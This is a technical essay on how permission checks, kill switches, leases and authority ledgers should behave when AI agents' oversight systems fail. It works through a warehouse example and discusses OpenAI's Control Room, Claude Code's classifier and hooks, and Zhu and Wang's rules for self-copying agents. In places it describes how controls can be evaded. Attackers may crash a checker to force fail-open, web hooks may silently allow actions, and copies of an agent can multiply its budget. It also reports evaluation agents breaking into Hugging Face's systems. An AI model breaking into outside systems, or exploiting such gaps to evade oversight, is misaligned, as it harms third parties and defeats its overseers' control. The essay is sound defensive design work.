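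### A rule for choosing between refusing and allowing

Let p be the chance that a call should have been denied, H the harm of wrongly allowing it and B the loss from wrongly blocking it. If the gateway allows the call, the expected loss is p × H. If the gateway refuses, it does damage only when the call was legitimate, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × B. The gateway should therefore refuse when

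`p × H > (1 − p) × B`

Suppose one call in a thousand should be denied, so p is 0.1%, and each wrongly blocked order costs $20 in faster delivery later.

| Harm of a wrong order (H) | Expected loss from allowing | Expected loss from refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50.00 | $19.98 | Refuse |
| $500 | $0.50 | $19.98 | Allow |

The two losses are equal when H is $19,980. The grant limits each of the warehouse's orders to $500, far below that amount. Changing a supplier's bank details could send $50,000 to the wrong account, so the gateway should refuse that change until the checker is working again. An agent with a narrow grant can therefore keep working through an outage that would stop an agent with broader permissions.

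The rule assesses the risk of each call separately, but an agent that has begun to order the wrong thing will probably continue. The checker normally enforces the $3,000 limit that would stop it, so that limit is unavailable during the outage. The officer can restore a limit by giving the gateway an outage allowance of, say, two orders, together worth at most $1,000. If the chance that the agent has gone wrong is still 0.1%, the expected loss for the whole outage is $1.

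B also changes as the outage goes on. Delaying a paper order by ten minutes probably does no harm, but delaying it over a weekend may leave the shelf empty, and interrupting a task halfway can do even more harm. The gateway could refuse orders for the first hour and then release the two-order allowance.

The same reasoning gives a time limit for reusing a decision. Suppose the officer withdraws a permission about once every T days, at random times. A stored approval that is t days old then has a chance of roughly t/T of being out of date. Putting t/T in place of p, the gateway can reuse the approval as long as

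`t < T × B / (B + H)`

With one withdrawal every 30 days and B at $20, the limit is about 28 hours when H is $500 and about 17 minutes when H is $50,000. These limits are too generous in practice because the calculation assumes that the stored approval was right to begin with and still fits the call, and it ignores the clustering of bad orders. Officers also withdraw permissions when something has gone wrong rather than at random, and the same trouble may have brought down the checker.

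### When an attacker can cause the outage

The rule's value of p comes from calls made on ordinary days. If somebody brings down the checker to get a forbidden call through, the calls that arrive during the outage are not typical of those calls.

The rule favoured allowing the $500 orders, but it would favour refusing them if attackers caused one outage in ten and placed half of the orders that reached the gateway during those outages. Averaged over all outages, p would rise from 0.1% to about 5.1%. The expected loss would then be $25.45 from allowing an order and $18.98 from refusing it.

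Failing open can itself raise p, because attackers who learn of it have a reason to overload the checker. They would also pick the most damaging call that the gateway still lets through, so H has to be the worst case, not the typical one. Estimates from past outages will not reflect such attacks if the gateway used to fail closed.

The gateway can't respond differently to attacks and accidents, because a timeout looks the same in both. For any call an attacker might want, the officer can instead assume that p is 1 and allow the call during an outage only if the company could bear all of H. Under that rule, the officer would allow two orders of paper from an approved supplier but not a change of bank details.

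If every call is refused while the checker is down, anyone who can bring down the checker can halt all purchasing. An agent could do this by accident if it retries refused calls so quickly that the checker can't recover. Refusing every call protects against forbidden orders, but the warehouse still has to protect the checker from overload and have another way to buy essential supplies.

### How much downtime to expect

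A checker that is available 99.9% of the time sounds reliable. Over 30 days, its downtime is

`43,200 minutes × 0.1% = 43.2 minutes`

If the gateway consults the checker on every call and fails closed, the restocking agent loses about 5,200 calls a month. The downtime grows when the checker depends on other services. If the checker needs a stock database that is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently, at least one of the two is down for about 86 minutes a month.

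The length of each outage matters as much as the total downtime. A gateway that reuses decisions for ten minutes would keep handling stock readings during 43 separate one-minute outages. In a single 43-minute outage, it would reach its limit after ten minutes and have to choose between refusing and allowing readings for the other 33.

A replica, or second copy of the checker, can take over when the first one fails. If each copy is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down one millionth of the time, or 2.6 seconds in 30 days. But independence is a strong assumption. If a tenth of each copy's downtime comes from causes that affect both, they are down together for about 4.3 minutes, 100 times as long.

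A power failure at one of Google's London sites in October 2026 shows how redundant copies can end up exposed to the same failure. Apigee X, Google's product for running API gateways, is designed to keep three copies of its data in separate zones, and it needs a majority of them to work. According to Google Cloud, a scheduling mistake had placed two of the three in the zone that lost power. The remaining copy couldn't form a majority, so Apigee X returned errors for seven hours and 19 minutes. Google has since added an alert for copies that end up in the same zone, and plans to enforce the separation strictly.

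### How one bad update reached every copy at Google

Separate zones offer no protection against a bad update that reaches all of them, as happened to Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. Ventrata reposted Google's full incident report for its customers as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) because the outage had disrupted their web orders and payments.

The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks policies and quotas before Google's services accept a request. A quota limits how much of a service a customer may use. Service Control runs separately in each region, with its own database.

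On 29 May, Google added a new quota check and installed it one region at a time. The gradual installation did not expose the fault, because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the databases, and Google's replication system copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, then crashed again each time it restarted.

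Customers' requests returned errors, which means Service Control failed closed, although nobody seems to have chosen this. BTW Media reports that existing computing and streaming resources largely kept working. The failures affected services that customers use to create, change or manage resources, including the one that handles access permissions. A customer who planned to recover by starting new machines in another region could have found that this step needed the broken check.

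Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The off switch for the faulty code took about 25 minutes to prepare and 40 to install everywhere. Smaller regions then recovered, but in larger ones so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. The copies lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which each copy waits longer after every failed attempt and varies the wait at random so that they don't all retry at once. The us-central1 region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, nearly four times the monthly downtime that 99.9% availability allows.

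Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down the system that publishes notices. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. At the warehouse, the officer's alarm and the page for withdrawing permissions shouldn't depend on the permission checker, because they are needed when it fails.

### What Google decided about failing open

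In its report, Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts so that "the functionality is isolated and fails open". That way, Service Control can still serve requests if one check fails. Google also promised to improve its testing so that programs handle errors correctly and fail open "if need be".

The report doesn't say which checks this applies to. That matters because, according to Google, the system that contains Service Control ensures that each request is both authorised and within quota. BTW Media argues that authorisation and quota checks should be treated differently. If Google lets a customer exceed a quota for an hour, it can work out the extra usage later, but if it stops checking who may open a file, the result could be worse than the outage. For creating new resources, BTW Media suggests that a limited local copy of recent policy might be safer than allowing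 or refusing every request.

The decision rule supports that distinction. An exceeded quota has a small H, and blocking every customer has an enormous B, so failing open makes sense for quotas. This doesn't show that the warehouse's gateway should also fail open for orders above $500. Google's choice is evidence about one kind of check, and Google made it after an outage in which refusing requests had been very damaging.

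Google also said it would spread replicated data in steps, with enough time to detect problems. This conflicts with fast withdrawal, because a permission the officer withdraws should end at every gateway within seconds. BTW Media proposes sending new policies as inactive data, testing them against realistic traffic and then activating them gradually. Each region would keep its last good policy if the new one was invalid.

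A withdrawal can't wait for such tests. The warehouse could give withdrawals a separate, fast route and a fixed format that can only remove one named agent's permission. A mistaken withdrawal would still reach every gateway at once, but it would stop one agent instead of crashing the checker.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI made the opposite choice from Google in Control Room, a system for stopping work on its research computers that it announced on 9 November 2026. Control Room covers every use of a model to generate output during research, including by agents in training and evaluation and in large data-processing jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes the procedure.

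1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment. The job's code registers with Control Room, links the job to an approved safety case (a written argument that the work is safe enough to run) and receives a job identifier.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, its code sends the identifier with the request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. Before generating anything, the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
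4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The job's code keeps running and can still send requests, but the engines refuse them.

The stop applies to every engine and model that the job uses, according to the technology news site Diario TI. It doesn't depend on the job's own code, which many separate teams of OpenAI researchers write and change often. Because the check is in the inference software, which has very few versions, a bug in an experiment can't disable it. OpenAI also runs continuous automated searches for engines that somebody has started without Control Room or with the connection switched off.

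The inference engine corresponds to the gateway in the warehouse case, and Control Room to the permission checker. But this gateway controls the model's output, not the tool calls that follow from it, so a script that the agent started earlier may keep running, as it could with CrowdStrike's switch.

The stop takes up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. The delay comes from a cache of recent authorisations, which the engines need because of the volume of requests. In NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay. That seems to require either a fresh check for every request or a cancellation message that reaches every engine at once.

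If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. Diario TI reports that this applies whatever the cause, including sabotage. Disabling the service therefore stops the research instead of letting agents act without permission checks. At the time of the announcement, the engines already did this for all research jobs with OpenAI's most advanced models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

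Under the decision rule, this is a reasonable choice for research. A training run that loses an hour can usually resume, so B is mostly the cost of idle computers and staff time. H can be far larger, as OpenAI learned in July 2026, when agents in one of its evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But every research job now depends on one service. At 99.9% availability, all of OpenAI's research inference would stop for about 43 minutes a month, and a bad update like Google's could stop it for hours.

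A company whose customers depend on the output would face a much larger B. Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public services. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI explained this by saying its public systems are more centralised and already have ways to take a model offline. Diario TI notes that OpenAI doesn't say how long those take.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to detect a problem and decide to stop, which can take far longer, as the September incident at OpenAI showed. According to NDTV, OpenAI says the failure of the automatic stop caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A faster mechanism wouldn't have ended that confusion, but a monitor that could send the stop order itself might have avoided it. The technology site CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't shown that Control Room alone would have prevented the earlier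 incidents.

OpenAI also expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. This default applies the fail-closed principle to slow human decisions, since the activity stops if staff don't reach an answer in time. But the 30-minute limit is more than 50 times the longest delay in Control Room, and the rule depends on staff following it.

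All the figures for Control Room come from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent assessment of how the system performs under different conditions or whether a job could bypass it. OpenAI also has not disclosed how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms, so outsiders cannot estimate how much legitimate work it has disrupted.

### What Claude Code does when a check gives no answer

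Developers who use a coding agent may never have chosen between these responses, because the product has defaults. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows that the defaults can differ even within one product.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions before they run, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Most file reads, and most edits inside the project folder, skip this review, so the agent can still make them if the classifier fails. Most shell commands and network requests have to wait.

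Developers can also add their own checks, called hooks, such as a script that runs before each tool call and can deny it. Anthropic documents what happens when a hook depends on a tool server that fails, and its July 2025 documentation covers scripts that end with an error. Armadillo, a set of third-party notes on Claude Code, describes hooks that call a web address.

| What goes wrong | Default result |
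|---|---|
| Anthropic's server reviews the session but gives no verdict on an action, for instance because the check times out | Claude Code denies the action |
| The server doesn't review the session at all | Claude Code sends the action to its own classifier instead |
| The classifier's reply is unreadable | Claude Code blocks the action |
| The classifier is unavailable to review a sub-agent's finished work | The main agent receives the work with a note to verify it |
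| A hook's tool server is disconnected or reports an error | The action continues |
| A hook's script ends with an error code other than 2, the code for "block" | The action continues |
| A hook's web address is unreachable or times out | The action continues |

The built-in classifier thus fails closed for actions, while hooks generally fail open. Failing open makes sense for the many hooks that only tidy up code or write a log, since a broken log script shouldn't stop a programmer's work. But if the warehouse connects its permission checker to Claude Code through a web hook and the checker crashes, orders it would have denied go through, and the officer may not notice.

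A checker that hangs could be even worse. According to Armadillo, a web hook waits up to 600 seconds by default. Each order might be held for ten minutes and then allowed without being checked. Newer versions of Claude Code let a developer set a script or web hook to block the action when the hook fails, but the developer has to know that the setting is needed.

Anthropic advises using permission rules instead of hooks for hard limits. Claude Code itself enforces rules that deny a command, in every mode, so they still work when a remote check doesn't. Instructions typed into the conversation are less reliable. The classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block the agent from uploading code, but it rereads the conversation each time, so the limit may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, even though no component has crashed.

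A system also needs a default for repeated refusals. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the server returns no verdict ten times in a row, Claude Code can end the agent's turn. When nobody is present and the run has no other means of approval, the action stays blocked once the classifier's blocks reach the limit, and the agent keeps working on whatever else it can do. That may be harmless for a coding task, but if the blocked action is the one order that keeps a hospital supplied, somebody has to receive an alert.

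BTW Media recommends testing such systems with blank fields, slow replies and unavailable databases, and confirming that bypassing one check doesn't also bypass the others. The warehouse could do this with a harmless test order that its checker always denies. The officer would crash the checker, then make it hang, then make it return an unreadable reply, and see each time whether the order reaches the supplier. Each failure needs its own test, because software that refuses the order after an unreadable reply may still allow it after a timeout.

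## How does authority pass from a failed controller to its replacement?

The permission checker approves or rejects individual tool calls, while a controller decides what the agent should buy. When the warehouse's main controller fails, the standby has to take over the authority to direct the restocking agent. If the standby takes over while the main controller is still working, both can order the same paper. But if it waits for a confirmation that never arrives, neither controller sets targets while the shelves empty.

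### Why the standby cannot settle the question alone

When heartbeats from the main controller stop, the standby can't tell whether that controller has crashed, paused or been cut off. Querying it doesn't help, because the query would travel over the same broken connection or reach the same paused program. Meanwhile, the main controller may still be able to reach the suppliers.

If the standby acts on its own guess that the main controller is dead, both controllers may be active. The warehouse therefore needs a third component to record which controller has the role, and the issuer can do this. The issuer gives the role to one controller at a time, and only that controller may act. But the issuer can't tell a dead controller from an unreachable one either, so it needs a way to end the main controller's authority without that controller's cooperation.

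### What a lease settles

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) solves a similar problem for computers that keep copies of files. It defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a text-formatting program from a file server and receives a 10-second lease on it. Five seconds later, the workstation can run its copy again without contacting the server. If somebody wants to install a new version, the server first requests approval from every leaseholder. If a workstation doesn't respond, the server waits for its lease to expire and then installs the new version, without having to determine whether the workstation crashed or lost its connection.

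At the warehouse, the issuer could lease the controller's role for 30 seconds, and the main controller could renew the lease every 10. If the renewals stop, the issuer waits for the lease to end and then gives the role to the standby. A main controller that has crashed can't interfere with the handover, and one that is cut off can use its own clock to determine when it has to stop.

Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the later version of the Andrew file system, which went ahead with updates when it couldn't reach a client. That avoided the wait, but the client could keep using old data until it next contacted the server, which it did at least every ten minutes. This may be tolerable for a file, but a controller that kept placing orders for ten minutes after losing its role would be a serious case of stale authority.

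The issuer may crash and lose its record of the leases it has granted. Gray and Cheriton suggest that it save only the length of the longest lease it has granted and, after a restart, wait that long before it gives another controller access. This delays a handover at the warehouse by about 30 seconds, but the issuer doesn't have to save every renewal to disk.

### How long the issuer has to wait

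The issuer and the main controller each use their own clock to time the lease. If the issuer's clock runs fast or the main controller's runs slow, the issuer may hand over the role while the main controller still treats its lease as valid. The opposite errors only end some leases earlier than necessary. At minimum, Gray and Cheriton require a known limit on clock drift, with the lease sent as a duration rather than a time of day.

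Let L be the length of the lease and d the largest relative clock error, so that for every second on the issuer's clock, the main controller's clock advances by at least 1 − d seconds. After the issuer has waited w seconds, a clock that is as slow as allowed shows w × (1 − d). The lease has certainly ended once that equals L:

`w × (1 − d) = L`

`w = L / (1 − d)`

With a 30-second lease and a 1% clock error, the issuer has to wait 30 / 0.99 = 30.3 seconds. If it waited only 30 seconds, the main controller's clock could show 29.7, and the controller could place orders for another 0.3 seconds.

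The error d is the difference between the two clocks' rates. If each clock may run up to 1% fast or slow relative to true time, one could be slow while the other is fast, and the wait grows to 30.6 seconds.

The main controller must also start counting when it sends its renewal request, not when the reply arrives. Otherwise a reply that takes two seconds would extend the controller's authority by two seconds without the issuer's knowledge. Gray and Cheriton handle this by subtracting the delivery time and an allowance for clock error from the holder's lease term. If a lease is shorter than these deductions, its holder can never use it, but everyone else must still wait for it to end.

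The formula assumes that clocks run steadily. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, points out that a computer's time of day can jump by minutes when an administrator or a time service corrects it, so programs should measure leases with a monotonic clock, which only counts forward and ignores such corrections.

### Choosing the length of a lease

A shorter lease shortens the coverage gap after a crash, but it also makes a brief network fault more likely to end a working controller's authority. In the table, the controller renews after a third of each lease and d is 1%.

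| Lease | Longest wait after a crash | Shortest fault that can end a healthy controller's lease | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 6.1 seconds | Just over 4 seconds | 1,800 |
| 30 seconds | 30.3 seconds | Just over 20 seconds | 360 |
| 5 minutes | 303 seconds | Just over 200 seconds | 36 |

The shortest harmful fault begins just before a renewal, when two thirds of the lease remain. A short lease is even worse if the fault cuts the issuer off from both controllers, because the main controller has to stop after a few seconds and the standby can't obtain the role, leaving neither in charge.

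In Gray and Cheriton's model of a file server, a 10-second lease produced only 4.5% more server traffic than a lease that never ended. They based this on the activity of one computer that was rebuilding a piece of software, so it is weak evidence about controllers. The warehouse has to weigh the harm of a late takeover against that of an unnecessary one. The restocking agent can follow its last targets for a few minutes without much harm, while each unnecessary takeover forces the standby to work out which orders are already under way. That favours a lease of 30 seconds or more over one of six seconds. A controller that adjusts the dose of a drug might need the shorter lease.

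### A controller that pauses after checking its lease

A controller loses its right to act when its lease expires, but the expiry can't stop a program that has already passed its own check. Suppose both controllers can place urgent orders directly with a supplier. The issuer gives each period of control an epoch number, and the main controller's is 41.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | The issuer renews the main controller's lease for 30 seconds |
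| 10:00:05.0 | The connection between them breaks, but the main controller can still reach the supplier |
| 10:00:29.0 | The main controller prepares a $480 paper order, checks its lease and finds one second left |
| 10:00:29.1 | The operating system suspends the main controller before it sends the order |
| 10:00:30.0 | The lease ends, and the suspended program can't react |
| 10:00:30.3 | The issuer gives the role to the standby, with epoch number 42 |
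| 10:00:32.0 | The standby sees that paper is low and orders $480 worth, which the supplier accepts |
| 10:00:45.0 | The main controller resumes at the instruction where it stopped and sends its own order, which the supplier also accepts |

The warehouse now has $960 of paper on the way, although both controllers followed the rules and every clock was right.

Checking the lease again just before sending would make this rarer but wouldn't rule it out, because the program can pause between the check and sending. Kleppmann reports that HBase, a widely used database, once had this fault. Programs in some languages pause from time to time to clear unused memory, and these pauses have occasionally lasted several minutes. The network can cause the same problem even when the program doesn't pause. In an incident at GitHub, the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds, long enough for an order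 sent under a valid lease to arrive well after the lease had ended.

A controller built on a language model has long waits even in normal operation. It may check its lease, query the model for the next order and receive a response 40 seconds later, by which time the lease may have expired. It therefore needs to check the lease again after the response, which would catch most of the late orders.

### Rejecting the late order at the supplier

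A fence at the supplier stops this late order, just as it stops one sent under withdrawn authority, as long as every order carries its controller's epoch number. The supplier stores the number 42 from the standby's order at 10:00:32. When the main controller's order arrives 13 seconds later with the number 41, the supplier rejects it. The maintainers of etcd, a program many companies use to coordinate their servers, publish a small demonstration in which a storage program rejects a client's request in this way after the client's lease expires.

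This leaves a small chance of a duplicate order if the supplier learns about a new number only from the orders it receives. Suppose the main controller resumes at 10:00:31 instead. The supplier has received nothing from the standby, so 41 is still the highest number it has seen, and it accepts the main controller's order. A second later, the standby orders the same paper. To prevent this, the standby should send its number to each supplier and wait for an acknowledgement, then read the list of recent orders before placing its own. Any order from the main controller will either be on that list or be rejected.

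Once every supplier checks the number, a bad clock can't let a late order through. The issuer might still replace a healthy controller too early, which wastes some effort, but each supplier will accept orders from only one of the two controllers. The lease then mainly determines how long the warehouse goes without a controller.

The numbers must never repeat or go backwards. An issuer that counts on one machine can lose the count if that machine fails, and if it counts separately on several machines, their counts can diverge. Kleppmann concludes that producing the numbers probably requires a consensus algorithm, which lets a group of machines agree on each value even if some of them fail.

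### How Google's Chubby handles a lost leader

In the 2000s, Google built a lock service called Chubby, which Burrows (2006) describes in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*. Programs obtain locks from the service, and each lock is a record that can have only one exclusive holder at a time. Two of Google's large storage systems used a Chubby lock to choose which server was in charge. Before Chubby, most of Google's distributed systems either chose a leader by improvised methods or waited for a human operator. They improvised if duplicated work did no harm, accepting that there might be two leaders at once. If correctness was essential, they waited, accepting that there would be no leader until the operator acted.

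A Chubby installation usually has five copies, three of which must be running. The copies elect a master by majority vote and promise not to elect another for a few seconds. They keep renewing this promise while the master works. Any two majorities of the five share at least one copy, so two masters can't hold valid promises from a majority at the same time.

In Chubby, a program that holds a lock keeps it through a lease, which the master normally extends by 12 seconds at a time. If the lease runs out by the program's own count, Chubby's software on that machine warns the program and blocks its requests to Chubby for a grace period of up to 45 seconds. If the connection returns in time, the program continues without a restart. The warehouse's main controller could similarly stop ordering when its lease ended but keep its task list in memory in case the issuer renewed the role.

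When the master of the Chubby lock service fails, lease timers stop until its replicas elect a new one, which usually takes a few seconds but has taken 30. The new master treats every lease as lasting as long as the old master could have allowed, so no lock passes to another client merely because the service was down. But if a leader that holds a lock fails during the same outage, nothing can replace it until Chubby recovers.

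Chubby doesn't itself stop a program without the lock from writing to a file, so the lock's holder sends a sequencer with its requests. The sequencer is a short text that names the lock and includes a number that rises whenever the lock goes from free to held. The file server rejects requests whose sequencer is out of date. Burrows estimates that adding the number to an existing system takes two extra statements and one extra parameter.

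### What remains when a tool cannot check the number

Even at Google, many servers couldn't check sequencers, so Chubby also offers a cruder protection. If a program releases its lock normally, another can take it at once, but if the holder has failed or become unreachable, Chubby prevents others from taking the lock for an extra period, which the program can set to at most one minute. Burrows calls this protection imperfect, and in the warehouse example an old order could still arrive after the standby takes over. With a one-minute delay, the standby would take over at 10:01:30.3. An order that left the main controller at 10:00:29 and spent 90 seconds in the network, as messages did at GitHub, would arrive at 10:01:59.

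The gateway can check the epoch number on the supplier's behalf. This blocks orders from a controller that resumes late, if they must pass through the gateway, but it can't stop an order that has already left the gateway.

Some suppliers can't compare epoch numbers but can recognise a repeated order number. For these suppliers, both controllers could base the order number on the shortage, for example "paper, refill 118", so the supplier ships only once. This fails if the controllers identify different shortages.

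Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm doing the work twice would cause. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect correctness. If two controllers send the same weekly stock report, somebody receives an extra email, so a lease without a fence is good enough. If both could change a patient's drug dose, either the tool has to check the fencing number or the handover has to wait until someone knows that the old controller has stopped.

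### Planned and emergency handover

Most of these difficulties disappear if the main controller can take part in the handover. Suppose the officer wants to update the controller's software at noon on Tuesday. The restocking agent has spent $2,600 of its $3,000 budget, and one $320 order is still unconfirmed.

1. The main controller stops starting new work and finishes what it can.
2. It sends the standby a list of open tasks, with the order number and last known state of each. The permission checker freezes the budget at $2,600 spent, $320 reserved and $80 free.
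3. The standby compares the list with the suppliers' records and confirms that it can continue every task.
4. In one indivisible step, the issuer ends the main controller's role, raises the epoch number and gives the role to the standby.
5. The standby sends the new number to the suppliers and starts work with the $80, while the $320 stays reserved.

The issuer has to end the old role and create the new one in a single step. If it ended the old role first, a crash before it created the new one would leave no controller, and if it created the new role first, a crash before it ended the old one would leave two. If the standby fails before the switch, the main controller still has the role and can resume once the checker unfreezes the budget.

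In an emergency, the main controller can't send a list or confirm anything, so the standby has to find substitutes for the list and the confirmations elsewhere.

| | Planned handover | Emergency handover |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the old controller's work | It stops by itself | The lease runs out, and the suppliers reject its epoch number |
| Open tasks | It supplies the list | The standby rebuilds the list from the records of the checker and the suppliers |
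| Remaining budget | The checker freezes an exact figure | Every order that may have gone through counts as spent |
| Confirmation | Both controllers confirm | Only the standby can confirm |
| Interruption | New orders wait during the transfer | New orders wait for up to 30.3 seconds, and then until the standby has rebuilt the list |

An emergency handover depends on records kept outside the main controller. If the permission checker tracks the budget, the standby can start with the same $80 as in the planned case. If the main controller instead kept the tally in its own memory and last saved it at 9:55, with $1,000 spent, it could have spent any part of the other $2,000 since then. The standby then has to start with nothing until the suppliers report their orders. The officer could approve a new $500 budget in the meantime, but total spending might then reach $3,500.

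A controller built on a language model may also have made arrangements that exist only in its conversation history, such as a supplier's promise to deliver on Thursday. Unless the controller saves them as it works, the standby will have no record of them.

If the standby sends the main controller a cancellation and gets no reply, it can't assume the cancellation worked. The same is true for the officer in Zhu and Wang's procedure for withdrawals. The standby can take over once the lease has ended and the fences are in place, but it still has to treat the old controller's unconfirmed orders as possibly real.

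### When an agent is replaced, copied or rolled back

A handover between controllers has one old holder of authority and one new one, but AI agents can change in less orderly ways, especially if they edit their own code. Zhu and Wang (2026) examine what happens to an agent's permissions when somebody replaces, copies or restores it in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. They call each version of an agent that receives its own authority a "generation".

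The main example is an agent that may spend 100 units. It produces two successors, each with a harmless change to its code. A checker that examines each successor separately finds that neither exceeds its predecessor's permission, and grants each of them 100 units. Together they can spend 200 units, although each decision looked correct.

Copying can also combine permissions in a harmful way. If one successor keeps the right to read customer data and the other keeps the right to send messages outside the company, together they could leak the data even if nobody approved that combination.

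If a system activates the successor and then shuts out the predecessor in a separate step, a crash between the two steps leaves both able to act.

Rollback is easier to overlook. Suppose the warehouse's agent has spent $1,000 of its $3,000 budget when the vendor installs the model that mistakes a case of twelve for a single item. The new version spends $480 on surplus paper, and the officer restores the old one from a backup. The backup records $2,000 as available, but only $1,520 is left. If the gateway identifies the old agent by its code, which has not changed, it may also accept a permission that the officer has since withdrawn.

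### The rule that Zhu and Wang propose

Zhu and Wang keep the record of authority in a ledger outside the agents. The ledger enforces a limit over all generations that descend from one grant:

`spent by all generations + left to active generations ≤ original grant`

When one agent replaces another, the ledger first reserves whatever the predecessor has left to spend. While the reservation lasts, the predecessor can't spend any more. A single commit then shuts out the predecessor and activates the successor. In one test, the predecessor had spent 90 of 100 units, so its successor could spend only 10.

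An agent that is copied also loses its authority at the moment the copies receive theirs, and the copies divide what it had left. If the warehouse's agent has $400 left, two copies might get $250 and $150. Copies of those copies divide the shares again, so copying can't increase the total.

A restored agent counts as a new generation, so it gets a new number and needs a new approval, even if its code is identical to an earlier version's. The approver must be someone the proposed successor's side doesn't control, so an agent can't approve its own successor through a second account.

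A replacement generation inherits whatever authority its predecessor had left, but if the officer withdraws a generation's authority, every generation descended from it loses authority too. This includes a copy that was offline at the time, which receives notice of the withdrawal when its next request is refused. The officer can let such a copy work again only by issuing a new grant that doesn't derive from the withdrawn one.

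The rule has a practical drawback in the researchers' prototype, which never lets two active copies hold the same kind of permission. Two copies of the restocking agent couldn't both order paper, even with separate budgets. The officer would have to let one order paper and the other order boxes. The general theory allows several holders if the ledger counts them, but the prototype doesn't implement this.

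### How far the tests go

The researchers ran 32 prepared cases, 14 that should be allowed and 18 that should be denied. They sent each case to the ledger both by direct call and through a message queue, and all 64 runs gave the expected answer. They also compared the rule with simplified versions of other approaches.

| Approach | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Trust an agent as long as its session lasts | 14 of 32 |
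| Require new approval after any change | 18 of 32 |
| Revoke along chains of delegation | 23 of 32 |
| Check each new generation separately against a fixed limit | 29 of 32 |
| Zhu and Wang's rule | 32 of 32 |

These alternatives aren't real products. The researchers chose the cases to expose the faults that their rule addresses, so the scores don't show how often each approach would fail in practice. The errors still illustrate what each approach lacks. For example, checking generations separately missed the copied budget, and requiring new approval after any change blocked all 14 legitimate successors.

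Another test stopped the program at 16 points during a replacement. After every crash, the ledger showed exactly one generation in charge, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in four. In 32 further runs, two successors competed for the same predecessor's authority in different orders, and exactly one won each time.

Zhu and Wang also connected the prototype to two public systems in which agents change or reproduce themselves, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, they created one changed descendant, started it as a new process and had the ledger transfer authority to it. The ledger then accepted the descendant's request and rejected the same request from its predecessor. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, they scripted the change and didn't run the system's open-ended self-improvement process.

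The prototype stores its ledger as a file on one machine, so the crash test doesn't show what would happen if several copies of the ledger lost contact with each other. The prototype also doesn't verify signatures or confirm who is calling, although the rule depends on both, and it can't merge two agents into one. Like every gateway, the ledger controls only the requests that reach it, so it wouldn't have stopped PocketOS's agent from using a token it found in a file.

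The paper's safety proofs show that, under the stated assumptions, authority can't multiply, but not that a successor will ever become active. That would also require messages to arrive and storage to work. The prototype has no timer that cancels an abandoned reservation, so if a successor fails after the ledger has frozen its predecessor's budget, neither may be able to act until somebody intervenes. A timer would shorten this period, but the ledger would have to cancel the reservation before letting the predecessor spend again. Otherwise, a delayed commit could still activate the successor.

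## What happens to the work, and who takes over, when an agent loses its permissions?

Work continues under new direction when a standby replaces a failed controller, but it stops partway if the purchasing officer withdraws the agent's permissions outright. Stopping partway does little harm to restocking, which consists of small, separate purchases, but some tasks are more dangerous half done than finished or never started.

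### Two tasks that are dangerous to interrupt

Suppose the warehouse is changing its stock database, and an agent is moving 10,000 records from the old one to the new one by copying each record and then deleting the original. After 5,000 records, the officer notices a suspicious change and withdraws all the agent's permissions. Each database now holds half the records. The restocking agent, which already reads the new one, finds no stock for half the goods and starts ordering items that are already on the shelves. The permission checker approves the orders because it checks them against the same incomplete database.

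Another agent controls a cold room where the warehouse stores medicines for a hospital. Every night it switches the cooling off for ten minutes to let ice melt from the coils, then switches it back on. If the officer withdraws its permission during those ten minutes, the gateway refuses the call that would restart the cooling. The room starts at 4°C and warms by 0.2°C a minute, and the medicines spoil above 8°C:

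`time until harm = (8 − 4) / 0.2 = 20 minutes`

In both cases the gateway enforces the withdrawal correctly, and the withdrawal itself causes the damage.

A task is in a safe state when people can leave it as it is without unacceptable harm. The migration is in a safe state when every program uses the complete old database or every program uses the complete new one. The cold room is in a safe state when the cooling is on and a thermostat in the room controls it. Switching everything off is the worst option there, although many people would consider it a safe way to stop. Some safe states are also temporary, such as a paused paper order, which is harmless only until the shelf is empty.

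A designer can often rearrange a task so that it passes through more safe states. The migration agent could copy all the records, compare the two databases, switch every program to the new one in a single step, and delete the old records a week later. If the agent stops before the switch, the programs keep using the old database, and if it stops afterward, they use the new one. This works only if the agent also copies any changes people make during the move. For the cold room, the designer could replace the separate "off" and "on" calls with one call, "off for ten minutes", and put the timer in the cooling unit, so that the cooling comes back on even if the agent has lost its permission.

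### Undoing, reading and finishing

If the steps can't be rearranged, the warehouse can prepare a way back. Before each step, the agent's software writes down a compensating step, which reverses the effect. If the agent stops after step k, a recovery program works backwards through the log:

`undo(k), undo(k − 1), ..., undo(1)`

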